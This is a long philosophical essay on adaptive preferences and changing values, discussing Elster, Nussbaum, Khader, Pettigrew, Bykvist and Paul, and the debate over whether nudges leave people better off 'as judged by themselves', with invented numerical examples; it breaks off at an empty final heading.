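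If Vasanti had convinced herself that life without her husband would be worse, just because she could not have it, she would have resembled the fox. But she still thought the abuse was bad. She may have correctly judged that she had nowhere to go, in which case Elster's diagnosis would not apply. Even where it does apply, it gives an official a reason to distrust a woman's contentment but no way to know what she would otherwise have wanted. Elster does suggest a test, since a lack of alternatives cannot explain what someone wants if she is free to do otherwise. The official could offer Vasanti a safe place to live and see whether she took it.

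For Nussbaum, the problem is what Vasanti accepted, regardless of how she came to accept it. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities that everyone should have, including bodily integrity, which covers safety from violence. She argues that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy, and a preference for enduring assault is an obvious example. Her view permits a government to prosecute the husband, open a refuge and teach women their rights, even if most wives in the district say they are satisfied. But it does not permit the government to make Vasanti leave, because people remain free not to use their capabilities.

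Nussbaum objects when states rank their citizens' ways of life, but she defends the list as a political minimum that people of different faiths could accept, and she treats it as open to revision. A man who believes that God gave husbands the right to beat their wives will still learn from the law that his government rejects his view, but that view fails her test of equal respect.

Serene Khader combines elements of both diagnoses in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She thinks a preference deserves suspicion if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions bad for flourishing, and we would expect her to give it up in better conditions. Vasanti's acceptance of her marriage seems to meet all three criteria. Khader also thinks that people with such preferences usually still reason for themselves, and often make sensible trade-offs in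 bad circumstances. She would therefore have the official talk to Vasanti before deciding what was wrong. He might learn that she was staying because she hoped for children and had no income, in which case a loan might help her more than information about her rights.

The official would have had to predict that Vasanti would change her mind, which is easier to see in hindsight. A change of mind in new surroundings also does not prove that the earlier view was wrong. A nun, for example, might stop wanting to live in poverty after a year in a rich household. Khader therefore needs the condition about flourishing, which requires a standard that the person concerned may not share, but she wants people from different cultures to work out that standard together and keep it minimal.

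All three philosophers would let the official give Vasanti a way out. They would disagree more about a neighbour who had thought hard about her life, concluded that a good wife submits to beatings, and would still think so if she were rich. Elster's diagnosis would not apply to her, and she would not meet Khader's third condition. Nussbaum would still want the law to protect her. A pragmatic subjectivist could agree, because a government may punish assault as a matter of justice without claiming to improve the victim's life by her own standard. But he would have to admit that prosecuting her husband might make her life worse by that standard.

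### In defence of adapted preferences

Adjusting to what is possible is often sensible. A girl who wants to be a ballet dancer but grows too tall may take up rowing and come to love it. Nobody thinks her coach should discount that love because she would not have rowed if she had been shorter. Donald Bruckner argues in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many preferences of this kind are fully rational and worth pursuing. He distinguishes good adaptive preferences from bad ones by whether the person endorses them.

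Endorsement works well for the rower, who can compare her sport with others and has friends who dance. It is less reliable when people have adapted the standards they use to judge their preferences. Vasanti might have endorsed staying with her husband because she believed a wife's duty required it. If the official had then asked her to reflect on that duty, she would have had to use ideas she had learned in the same place. She thought the abuse was bad, so she could still have noticed a conflict, but a woman who had adapted more completely might not have.

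Many disabled people say their lives are going well and that they would not want to be rid of their disabilities. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), Elizabeth Barnes argues that anyone who dismisses such reports as adaptive must already assume that disability is bad for people. The same reasoning would let a hostile society dismiss a gay man who says he is glad to be gay. He too prefers something that he did not choose and that brings him trouble, but the trouble comes from how others treat him.

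Her argument allows that preferences may be adaptive in other cases. Hunger weakens people and makes them ill, so we have good reason to think it harms them, whether or not they say they mind it. It is much less clear that deafness harms a man who signs fluently, lives among other signers, and says he lacks nothing he wants. An official who calls this man's satisfaction adaptive but accepts the word of a deaf man who longs to hear is choosing evidence to fit his own opinion. Patients who adjust to serious illness raise a similar problem for health spending.

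In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Rosa Terlazzo (2018) argues that an adapted preference can be both good and bad for the person who has it, depending on the point in her life from which we judge it. Her argument relies on transformative experiences, which change what people care about in ways they could not have foreseen. Suppose a clever girl leaves school at ten to keep house for her brothers. By forty she loves the work and takes pride in it. In invented numbers, her life at home is now worth 6 to her, while an office job would be worth 3, because she would find it lonely and pointless. If she had stayed at school, she would have become someone for whom office life was worth 8.

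On these figures, keeping house is the better life for the woman of forty, and leaving school was still bad for the girl of ten. Terlazzo thinks this holds on all the most plausible theories of well-being. It also suggests that officials should keep the woman's nieces in school, even if the girls expect to keep house and are happy with the idea, but that they have much less reason to push their aunt to take an office job. If she asks whether she has wasted her life, an honest answer would include both numbers.

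### Is it enough to widen people's options?

The least intrusive response to adaptation is to give people more options and let them choose. Officials who open a clinic or a school for adults do not override anyone. But the Pomona teacher doubts that this solves the problem, because people with malformed preferences will follow them when they are free to decide. A widow who thinks her health does not matter may never visit the clinic.

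He suggests correcting such preferences through education, mostly of children, whom nearly everyone thinks adults may treat paternalistically. But parents may object if a school contradicts what they teach at home, and educating children does not help a sixty-year-old widow who has already come to accept too little.

Sen gives some reason to think that new options can change how adults see themselves. He treats a household as a place where people cooperate to produce things and then have to divide them. In one model of bargaining, which he takes from the mathematician John Nash, a couple arrives at the division that maximises the product of their gains over what each would have if cooperation broke down. Suppose a husband and wife have 10 units of food to share. If they separated, he would have 4 and she would have none. If *h* is his share and *w* is hers, they maximise

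(*h* − 4) × *w*, where *h* + *w* = 10.

He gets 7 units of food and she gets 3. If she could earn enough outside the home to have 2 units on her own, they would maximise (*h* − 4) × (*w* − 2), and her share would rise to 4, even if she stayed and the household had no more food than before.

Sen thinks Nash's model leaves out people's perceptions. Other things being equal, a woman will get less if she attaches little value to her own well-being, or if the family thinks she contributes little. He argues that outside earnings can improve both perceptions, and also her position if the marriage fails. He cites Zarina Bhatty's study of women who made cheap cigarettes in Allahabad. Bhatty found that most had more money to spend and more say in spending it. Many said their families treated them better, and they had a clear sense of what their work was worth.

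Maria Mies found that the lace makers of Narsapur sold to the world market, but that employers recruited them as housewives who made lace at home in their spare time. The women did not regard this as real work and could not bargain for a fair wage. Extra income may therefore do little for a woman if the way she earns it doesn't change how she sees herself.

Sen also compares five large regions in 1980. In Africa outside the north, women were 0.645 times as likely as men to do paid or other "economic" work, and their life expectancy was 1.071 times men's. In southern Asia the ratios were 0.336 and 0.989. But northern Africa, which had by far the lowest work ratio (0.158), had a life expectancy ratio of 1.050, almost the same as western Asia's. Sen draws no definite conclusion from so few regions, which also differ in many other ways, and the figures do not measure what the women valued.

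Widening options therefore works best for people like Vasanti, who put up with something because they see no way out. It also makes people's choices better evidence of what they value, if they can afford the new options and know somebody who has tried them. If the widow can reach a free clinic and has neighbours who go there, but still stays away, an official has less reason to think that she does so for lack of choice.

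Officials still have to decide which options to provide, and people cannot choose options that do not yet exist. If a council asks a group of poor widows how to spend a grant, they may ask for repairs to a temple and not mention food or medicine. Nussbaum and Khader could use their standards of basic flourishing to argue for building a clinic instead. Pragmatic subjectivists could argue that health helps people pursue almost anything they value, including worship, and that the widows might well choose a clinic after hearing from women who already have one. If they still wanted the temple repaired after hearing these arguments and talking to those women, a council that built the clinic for their good would be overruling them. It could still build the clinic because the state owes everyone medical care, and let the widows decide whether to use it.

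## When a person's values change, which values should a decision serve?

A widow who starts going to a clinic because her neighbours recommend it may decide that she was wrong to neglect her health. But people's values also change when neither the old ones nor the new ones are mistaken. A man who lived for adventure at twenty-five may care most about his garden at seventy. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, observes that a person's concept of the good at one time may conflict radically with the same person's concept at another. Anyone who wants to decide by a person's values then has to say which ones, and there are four main candidates:

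- the values the person has at the moment of decision
- the values the person will have when the results arrive
- the values the person holds for most of his or her life
- all of these together, with a weight for each

Two pension offers in Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) make it less obvious that people should decide by their present values, even though those are the only ones they have. If Erik pays in an extra £50 this month, his pension scheme will send him to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but probably won't enjoy it then. Fernando can make an irreversible choice to have his scheme give a tenth of his pension to effective charities once he retires. He thinks this is an excellent use of the money, but he knows that by then he will prefer to give it to his children.

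Someone who goes only by present values need not tell Erik to pay, because Erik wants to ride roller coasters only for as long as he likes them, and he already wants his ninety-year-old self to have a pleasant day. The philosopher Derek Parfit called desires like this conditional on their own persistence. Fernando's desire is not conditional in this way, because he thinks the charities should get the money whatever he comes to feel about them. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) says that ideals are typically unconditional too. He wants to be honest and healthy in the future even if he has become dishonest and lazy by then. Giving people more information will not remove conflicts like Fernando's, since he already knows he will change his mind.

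### Parfit's poet and Parfit's Russian

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a man who always wanted to be a poet, and wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. He then changes his mind. If he should go by the values he has held for most of his life, he should write poems that he no longer wants to write. If he should go by his present values, or by the ones he will have when the poems are finished, he need not write them. If all his values count, he has some reason to write, though perhaps not much.

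Most people would find it odd to say that he has any reason at all. Pettigrew gives a starker example. Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, but now she cares only about particle physics. On the same day, some friends ask her to join their band and a university offers her a place to study physics. Her old ambition lasted longer, but it would be strange for a friend to tell her to turn down the university because of that.

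Parfit's other case makes it harder to ignore earlier values. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates in several years, and he means to give the land to the peasants. He knows his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think he has ceased to exist. Suppose he does lose them, and in middle age he asks her to help him keep the land.

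The husband's values favoured giving the land away when he signed the document, but they favour keeping it when he asks his wife to revoke it. If she always went by his present values, she would have helped him sign and would later help him revoke the document. If she went by the values he would have when the inheritance came, she would never have encouraged him to sign. If she went by the values he held for longest, she might not know which those were until he died.

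The young man wants to help the peasants more than he wants to improve his own life, so the case is only partly about well-being. Haybron and Tiberius would not count that wish in a policy meant for his good. But he may also think that life as a rich landlord would be a disaster for him, however much he enjoyed it, and this is a personal welfare value. His middle-aged self disagrees, and both are competent adults judging their own life.

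### Choices that change the chooser

The Russian's change of heart might have come about gradually, but some decisions change a person's values more or less directly. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit called these "big decisions". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, she described them as irrevocable, or nearly so, and as changing the core of the person who makes them. She thought they were not subject to rationality, because they alter the beliefs and desires that a person would use to judge them.

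L. A. Paul developed the idea in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what something is like and she could not have learned this any other way. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is epistemically transformative, but it is unlikely to change her life. An experience is personally transformative if it changes her core preferences, her goals or the way she lives. Paul reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that are both, and her main example is having a first child.

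These changes cause different problems for standard decision theory, in which a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total. If a woman cannot know what it is like to be a parent, it is not clear how she can give parenthood a value. If parenthood will change what she cares about, it is not clear whether she should use her current values or her later ones, since a sleepless night may seem pointless to her now and worthwhile later.

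Some philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people know about what a new experience will be like. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has helped to raise a much younger sibling has some evidence of what being a parent is like. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can describe the experience. They argue that it would be reasonable to look inside. Paul answers that a person who relies on other people's reports is not choosing authentically, because she has not given the experience a value of her own.

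This may or may not be a good reason for a woman to distrust statistics about motherhood, but it matters much less for an official. He cannot imagine what life is like for several thousand strangers, so he has to rely on what people in their position report. But he still needs to know whether to ask people who have been through the change or people who have not.

If a big decision literally replaced one person with another, as the Russian says, a woman who expects motherhood to change her would have no selfish reason to save for her old age. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Rebecca Chan uses the idea of replacement against Pascal's wager, the argument that people should try to believe in God because believers may gain infinite happiness. If faith would turn an unbeliever into someone else, the new person's happiness would not benefit the unbeliever. But Chan distinguishes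 between being the same person and having the same practical identity, which includes a person's goals and core preferences.

### Whether to move

Suppose the woman who turned down a job to stay near her sister gets another offer from the same city. She values family and familiar places and isn't very ambitious. She knows that if she moves, she will come to care more about her work and about the freedom of living among strangers. The table gives invented scores out of 10 for how good each life is by her values now and later.

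| | Staying | Moving |
|---|---|---|
| By her present values | 8 | 4 |
| By her later values, if she stays | 8 | 3 |
| By her later values, if she moves | 2 | 9 |

She should stay if she judges by her present values, on which staying scores 8 and moving scores 4. She should move if she judges each life by the values she would have while living it, since moving then scores 9 and staying scores 8. Choosing by the values she holds for most of her life does not settle the matter, because those values depend on her choice. If she is 35 and lives to 85, she will spend fifty years, most of her adult life, with values that favour whichever option she chose.

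She could instead combine the scores. Let *w* be the weight of her present values, between 0 and 1, and let her later values have the rest. Moving then scores

4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w*,

and staying scores 8*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8. Moving wins only if 9 − 5*w* is greater than 8, so *w* must be below 0.2. Her later values would have to count more than four times as much as her present ones. This is because she would give up a lot by her present standards, and a woman who stayed would be nearly as happy as a woman who moved.

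Pettigrew defends a method of this kind. He proposes treating a decision-maker as a group made up of their past, present and future selves. For each possible outcome of an option, the decision-maker takes a weighted average of how much these selves would value it, then multiplies that average by the outcome's probability according to their present beliefs. They add up the results for each option and choose the one with the highest total. Pettigrew does not average the beliefs of past, present and future selves, because he thinks that present beliefs, if they are rational, already take account of what the person has learned and expects to learn.

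His main example is Aneri, who can train as a police officer or work in conservation. By her present values, which favour conformity only slightly over self-direction, policing scores 3 and conservation 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more, and policing will score 10 by her new values. If she chooses conservation, her values won't change. If her past values get no weight, policing scores higher overall when her present values get a weight of less than 5/7, or about 0.71. Aneri can therefore give most of the weight to her present values and still join the police, whereas the woman with the sister should stay unless she gives her present values very little weight.

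The method doesn't determine how large the weights should be. Giving every year of adult life the same weight, which might seem fair, can make the decision depend on when the woman acquired her present values. Suppose she is 35, has had those values since she was 20, and will live to 85. If she moves, they get 15 of the 65 years, so *w* is about 0.23, moving scores about 7.8, and she should stay. If she had acquired them at 25, they would get 10 of 60 years, moving would score about 8.2, and she should go. It is hard to believe that what she cared about at 22 could make this difference. But if past values get no weight, the Russian's wife can ignore everything he believed when he made her promise.

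Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, suggests that how much an attitude to another time of life counts might depend on factors such as how long the person has it, where it came from, how closely the person is connected psychologically with the self who lives at that time, and how valuable the attitude's object is. These suggestions are sensible, but people will disagree about how to combine them. Officials who want to avoid taking a view about what is good for people could not use the last one.

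The woman may also be unsure how she will change. Suppose she comes to love the city with probability *p* and otherwise keeps her present values. Even if she gives all the weight to her later values, moving scores 9*p* + 4(1 − *p*), which exceeds the 8 for staying only if *p* is above 0.8. If she gives her present values a weight of 0.1, *p* must be above about 0.89. She could ask people who have moved, but most of them may have been keener to go than she is. The philosopher Sarah Moss makes a similar point about childbirth. If half of all mothers call it miraculous but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do, a woman who doesn't know whether she will have one doesn't know that her chance of finding childbirth miraculous is a half.

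Pettigrew admits that his method can give different answers depending on how much detail a person uses to describe the outcomes. He imagines deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie, who may be an introvert or an extrovert. As he becomes more confident that she is one or the other, he will usually come to value that trait and dread the other. If he describes the outcome as becoming Sophie's parent, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If he distinguishes all the ways Sophie might turn out and his own beliefs and values might develop, adopting scores 0. He recommends a description detailed enough to include everything that any of his selves will ever care about. A government could not attempt this for thousands of people, though a person choosing for herself can.

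Paul objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves like other people. A council has to treat its residents as separate people when it averages their scores. But a woman deciding whether to move wants to know what to do with her own life, and may feel that averaging the scores of her present and future selves doesn't answer that question. Pettigrew could reply that the woman can hardly integrate her later values with her present ones before she has them, and that ignoring the later ones would be worse.

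### Options that each make themselves preferred

Saying that a person should go by her later values is ambiguous, because those values can depend on what she does. Bykvist describes a philosopher who can teach in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden. Whichever he does, he will come to prefer it. If he should judge both lives by the values he will actually have, then whichever life he chooses will be better for him. He can't use this rule to decide, because he would have to know which life he will choose before he could work out which he should choose.

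A choice can also lead a person to prefer the option they rejected. *Prudence for Changing Selves* (Bykvist 2006) discusses a person who will prefer to be single if he marries and married if he stays single. In the later paper, Bykvist explains that marriage would give him perfectionist ideas about marriage that his own could not meet. Pettigrew's example is Cheragh, who has been planning a great novel for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards, so she would think the book a failure and wish she had not bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and regret not having written a book that would have met them.

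Bykvist's solution is to let each possible self judge only the life it leads. To compare Oxford with Sweden, the philosopher should ask how strongly he would favour each life if he were living it. The woman who might move should compare the 9 with the 8 and ignore the other scores. It does not matter that she would look down on her old life from the city, because her feelings about a life she is not leading have no bearing on how good that life is.

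Bykvist supports this with a case in which both possible selves have the same preference. Suppose, for example, that a man would rate single life 0 (neutral) and marriage −2 (slightly bad) if he were single. If he were married, he would rate marriage 6 (good) and single life 8 (even better). He prefers single life in both cases, but he would be indifferent to his life if he were single and glad of it if he were married. Bykvist concludes that marriage is better for him, and that his preference between the two lives does not settle which is better.

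That seems right for this man, but the same rule is harder to accept for the woman in Hall's example. She rated her life as highly when she was ill as when she was an athlete, so on Bykvist's rule the two lives would be equally good, and the illness would again seem to have made little difference. On Pettigrew's method, the illness would count as a loss. If she would have rated life with the illness at 3 when she was well, and those earlier values have a weight of 0.2, that life scores 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 8 = 7, instead of the 8 she gave it when she was ill.

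Bykvist's work on changes within a single life leaves some room for this. He argues that how well off someone is at a given time depends only on her attitude to that time while she is living through it, but that her attitudes to other times can still affect how well her life goes as a whole. He imagines a writer who finishes her greatest work and falls into a coma just before her publisher releases it. Its publication does not make her better off during the coma, but it is good for her that she achieved what she had worked for. Similarly, the athlete's failure to fulfil her old wish to stay strong could make her life worse as a whole, even if she no longer minds. Bykvist does not say how much such wishes count.

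Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, thinks that he runs two questions together. She takes Thomas Nagel's example of a man who has an adventurous youth and a quiet old age. She supposes that when the man is young, he values his youth at 10 and his old age at −5, and when he is old, he values them at −3 and 7. The first question is how well off he is in his youth, counting everything he cares about then, and the answer is 10 − 5 = 5. The second is how good his youth is for him, counting how he values it both when young and when old, and the answer is 10 − 3 = 7. For old age the answers are 4 and 2. The total for his life is 9 either way.

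Moreno also explains why Bykvist's rule seems so natural. A young woman who loves grapes may know that she will dislike them when she is old. If she says she favours grapes in old age, she probably means only that she would like some now, and she doesn't care whether her older self eats any, so only her older self's taste matters. But a young man who dreads a quiet old age may really want to avoid one, and then whether he gets part of what he wants depends on how he lives later.

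The woman who might move therefore has to decide what her 4 means before she can use the table. It may mean that the person she is now would not enjoy the city. If so, it is like Erik's love of roller coasters and gives her little reason to stay, because she will change. But it may mean that she does not want to become someone who sees her sister twice a year, however contented that person would be. In that case she has a real conflict of values, and setting *w* at 0 would be a mistake.

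### Are the two nines the same size?

All these calculations assume that a score means the same thing under different sets of values. If city life made the woman more effusive, she might call her life a 9 when she would earlier have called an equally good life a 7.5. With that correction, moving scores 7.5 − 3.5*w*, which is below 8 whatever weight she chooses.

In many decisions, the same later self would judge both options, so inflating her scores by a fixed amount such as 1.5 would leave the gap between them unchanged. But here the woman who moves and the woman who stays each score only the option they chose, so inflating one woman's scores favors her option. Pettigrew therefore concludes that their scales must match completely, in where zero falls as well as in how much a point is worth.

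One way to match them is to score each person's worst imaginable outcome as 0 and the best as 1. Pettigrew objects that someone who imagines ever more horrifying tortures would then give a higher score to a lemon ice cream, though he likes it no more than before. Surveys that ask people to place their lives between the worst and best possible life face a similar problem. People who have suffered a calamity often soon report about as much well-being as they did before. One possible explanation, which Pettigrew mentions, is that they now compare their lives with a worse one. If the woman in Hall's example did the same, her two equal ratings do not show that she valued her life equally at both times.

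In Pettigrew's own method, people compare changes in their values with differences they already understand. Before the move, the woman rated staying and moving 4 points apart. Suppose that after a few years in the city she says she values her life there more than she did before, by exactly that amount. On her old scale it now scores 4 + 4 = 8, so moving would never beat staying. One more such comparison, about a different outcome, would determine the rest of her new scale.

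But she can make such comparisons only if she remembers accurately how much she used to care about things, and she may remember her old life as drearier than it was. She also cannot make them until she has moved, so when she is deciding, she has to rely on what other people say about how much they changed and on her guess that she resembles them. Paul doubts that people can meaningfully compare their own changed selves at all, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that research on how disabled people judge their own welfare suggests such comparisons are difficult.

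Bykvist is more optimistic about such comparisons. People generally understand the statement that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath, even if they can't say exactly how to measure love. He also points out that some comparisons need no common scale. If someone would hate one life while living it and love another, the second is better for her, however many points either is worth. This rules out some terrible choices, but it doesn't help the woman, who would be happy in either place. She would be unwise to move for the sake of one point.

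### Choosing for someone else

When the woman chooses for herself, she also decides how much her later values should count. But suppose a housing officer has to decide whether to repair her flat or rehouse her in the city. An officer who sets *w* at 0.1 gives moving a score of 8.5 and rehouses her. If a colleague sets *w* at 0.3, moving scores 7.5 and she stays. Both can truthfully say they considered all her values. The figures in the table can't be used to tell which weight is right, so officers who choose the weight are also choosing whether she moves.

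Her later approval would not show that the officer had chosen well. If he moves her, she will score city life 9 and her old life 2, and she will probably thank him. If he repairs the flat, she will score staying 8 and moving 3, and she will thank him for that. Her gratitude would be sincere in both cases. This also weakens Thaler and Sunstein's test for nudges, which is whether they make people better off as judged by themselves. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) discusses Paul and Sunstein's worry that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it led to an experience that changed their values.

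Pettigrew's example of Deborah gives another reason to distrust later approval. She has a virus, and if she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. If she didn't wait, she would love the child she had and would not wish she had had a different one. But hardly anyone would think this is a good reason for her to conceive now, or for a doctor to advise it.

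Later regret is no better as a test, since Cheragh will regret her decision whatever she does. Approval and regret are more informative when people's values have not changed. For example, if a man cares about the same things as before and says his new flat is warmer than he expected, the officer has learned something about the flat.

The housing officer could ask the woman how much her later values should count, instead of setting the weight himself. This fits the consent test. He should first tell her that she would probably come to love the city, since that is one of the main facts about the move. This would reassure many people, and they would agree to go. But she might reply that she knows she would be happy there and does not want to become a person who could be happy so far from her sister.

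If that is her answer, Haybron and Tiberius's argument from respect implies that the officer should repair the flat. He might still think that moving would be the prudent choice, but a rule of prudence is about how a person should run her own life, and it does not follow that anyone else may impose it on her. Pettigrew (2021) remarks in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that philosophers have written at length about how changing values affect rational choice but have hardly considered how they affect autonomy. If the officer overruled the woman for the sake of her later self, he would be putting a self who will exist only if she moves ahead of the woman who objects now.

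Her later self will also be a competent adult with authority over her own affairs, and a decision based only on what she accepts today may leave that later self with nothing to decide. The officer can sometimes respect both selves by keeping the choice open. If she agrees, he could rehouse her for a year and hold her old flat. Fernando's scheme could have him renew his gift each year. A trial year would let the woman find out what the city is like, but if she stayed, it might be because the year had changed her rather than because she had been wrong about the city.

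Keeping choices open also favors one set of values over another. Fernando may want to bind himself because he does not trust the man he will become, and a scheme that prevents this favors his later self. The Russian's wife has to choose between a promise she made to her husband when he was young and a request he makes in middle age. Doctors can face a similar conflict when a patient with dementia seems content with a life she once said she would never want, but unlike the Russian, she may be unable to argue about which of her wishes should count.

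## What if the decision itself changes people's values?

A housing officer who moves a woman to the city may change what she cares about, but only as a side effect. Officials can also change people's values on purpose, and this may be cheaper than serving the values people already have. Suppose a council sends helpers to the homes of older residents, who want company and some say in when they get up. By those standards, the residents rate the service 5 out of 10, and would rate it 7 if the council hired more helpers. The council could spend much less by having its current helpers tell residents every morning how lucky they are to get any help. After a year, most residents might no longer expect company or a choice of hours, and might rate the same hurried visits 8.

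The daily reminders score 8 by the residents' later values, compared with 7 for the extra helpers. But by the residents' initial values the reminders have achieved nothing, because the visits are no better than before and still score 5. This seems to be a reason to judge every policy by the values people held before it began.

A good deal of education would count as bad under that rule. Suppose the council replaces one visit a week with a reading group, for residents who have never cared about books. The service has got worse by their initial values, and they would rate it 4. But they come to love the group, and a year later they rate the service 8.

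| | By initial values | By the values residents end up with |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 5 |
| More helpers | 7 | 7 |
| Daily reminders | 5 | 8 |
| Reading group | 4 | 8 |

Giving some weight to each set of values, as Pettigrew does for one person's choices, can't put the reading group ahead of the reminders. The two score equally well by later values, and the reminders score better by initial ones.

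The two cases differ in how residents would rate their old service by their new values, a comparison missing from the table. Residents who have learned to expect little would give the old service an 8 too, since nothing about it has changed. Those who have come to love reading might give it a 3. So the reading group benefited residents by the values they ended up with, while the reminders didn't benefit them by either their old values or their new ones.

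But we cannot use this comparison to distinguish education from indoctrination. Lonely residents recruited by a sect might rate their new lives 8, even though they would once have rated such lives 4, and they too might now rate their old lives 3.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein test nudges by whether they make people better off "as judged by themselves". The economist Robert Sugden argues that this phrase has two meanings and that the book switches between them. On one reading, Sugden explains in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016), people's judgements are the ones they would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. This reading covers a great many nudges, but it relies on purified preferences, the ones people would have under those ideal conditions.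 Hausman, in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that this standard conflicts with behavioural economists' own finding that people have no stable ranking of their options.

Sugden gives the example of Bill, who eats a high-fat diet for years and thinks he is eating sensibly until he has a heart attack. An expert may be right that Bill would have eaten differently if he had taken in the evidence. But Bill never thought his diet was a mistake, so a nudge towards salad would have followed the expert's judgement, not his.

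On the other reading, the test is about people who know they lack self-control. Thaler noticed that his dinner guests were spoiling their appetites with a bowl of cashew nuts, so he took it away, and they thanked him. Sugden accepts that the guests wanted this nudge, but he doubts that such cases are common. He imagines asking Jane, who is seriously overweight, why she chooses cake over fruit. She might say that she can't resist it. But she might also say that she doesn't want to live to a great age, that she will eat better in a few years, that her fat grandparents lived long lives, or that the experts keep changing their minds. Only the first answer admits a lack of self-control, and Sugden guesses that most people would prefer one of the others.

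Sunstein replies in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) that he and Thaler accept that nudges are paternalistic, and meant the test only to limit what paternalists may do. He thinks it is easy to apply in most cases. In one of his examples, Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, and is glad when his doctor sends text messages. In another, Ted wants to give up smoking, and gruesome pictures on cigarette packets help him do it. Sunstein also asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, and 70 per cent said they did.

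Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, was not convinced by the survey because it asked about any problem, large or small, in any part of life, and began by telling people that many others believe they have one, which is itself a nudge. He would rather count how many people use devices that restrain them. One British betting firm with 2.7 million online users had a "panic button" for gamblers who wanted to lock themselves out. Gamblers used it to lock about 3,000 accounts a week, or about one in 900. The true extent of the problem may be greater, though, since a gambler who cannot stop may also be unable to press the button.

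The test is much harder to apply when a nudge produces the preference people use to judge it. In one of Sunstein's examples, Mary prefers the cheap "Bronze" health insurance plan, which is her default, but she would have preferred the expensive "Gold" plan if that had been the default. Thomas is unsure whether to have a risky operation. He will agree if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, and refuse if his doctor stresses what he could lose by agreeing.

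Sunstein concedes that Mary and Thomas will think themselves better off whichever way someone nudges them, so the test cannot determine which nudge to use. He thinks officials then have to ask directly which option is better for people's welfare, or find out what informed people choose when they have no default. The test still rules out some nudges. If a redesigned canteen steers Gretchen from rich food to salad and she dislikes the salad, the nudge fails the test. He admits that this may not reassure people much if officials can change what people like, and cites the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero comes to love Big Brother.

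Sugden argues that the doctor has changed only the context in which Thomas considers the operation, not his preference, as Sunstein thinks. If Thomas happens to read a website that stresses the risks shortly before surgery, he may wish he had refused. His judgement depends on the context, and officials cannot use the test to decide which judgement counts unless they add a further standard.

This seems right about Thomas, but less so about people whose new values last. A resident who has loved novels for ten years will not stop because of a website. Officials can also get different answers from the same people by asking different questions. If the council asks residents after a year of reminders how satisfied they are, they will say 8, and the reminders will seem to pass. If it asks whether the service has improved, they may well say it is the same.

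In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) apply the test to transformative experiences, which can change the values people judge by. They conclude that the test gives no unique answer, since people might be happy with either choice. They think criteria of welfare might settle the matter, but that there are serious questions about whether the two lives can be compared. Using such criteria would also worry pragmatic subjectivists, because officials would have to decide what welfare is after all.

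### Do people benefit from values that are easier to fulfil?

If the residents really are content with less, the reminders may not have done them good. Richard Arneson raises a similar problem for desire theories in *Human Flourishing versus Desire Satisfaction* (1999). On these theories, someone who can influence his own desires seems to have reason to want whatever is easiest to get, so a struggling violinist could improve his life by coming to want only to own a violin. Objectivists such as Arneson think this is backwards, because people should try to want what is worth having.

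A subjectivist can't say that, but Shogenji's *Reshaping Values for Your Own Good* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025) argues that subjectivists can still advise people on what to value. On his theory, a person's life goes well at a given time to the extent that the conditions she is aware of at that time match what she values at that time. In his example, you are choosing between becoming a modestly successful musician and living in idle comfort, and you value the two lives equally now. If you become a musician, you will come to value that life more. If you choose idleness, you will grow bored with it, though you may still prefer it to a musician's life because you will have come to hate discipline.

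Suppose the musician would rate her own life 8, and the idler would rate his own life 4 and a musician's life 2. The idler therefore prefers idleness. But Shogenji, like Bykvist, lets each possible self judge only the life it leads, so he compares the musician's 8 with the idler's 4.

The idler can work this out too, by imagining what he would think if he were a musician. Shogenji calls a person's values defective if getting what she values would give her a lower score of this kind than some alternative would. Such a person has reason to change her values, perhaps by spending time with musicians until she likes practising.

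Shogenji also thinks that many pairs of lives cannot be ranked. A musician and a philosopher may each be glad of their choice for such different reasons that neither life is better, but the two are not equally good. Someone choosing between the two lives can then take either without regret.

Shogenji can't easily deny that the reminders benefited the residents, since they know how short the visits are and now value what they get at 8. He could say that an 8 given with low expectations can't be compared with a 7 given with high ones. He could also doubt that the contentment will last, since a resident may visit her sister in the next town and see what good care is like. He gives a similar reason for avoiding self-deception when he says that false beliefs lead to bad plans. But the residents have no false beliefs about their care, and some may never see good care elsewhere.

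Most people will think it absurd that talking residents out of their hopes could be better for them than improving their care. Shogenji would reject this objection, because he doesn't use intuitions about cases to assess theories of well-being. Even if he is right about what benefits the residents, it doesn't follow that the council may talk them out of their hopes. His advice is for people deciding how to change their own values. A woman may train herself to be content with little as part of running her own life, but that doesn't entitle a council to do it to her to save money.

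### Can better lives score worse?

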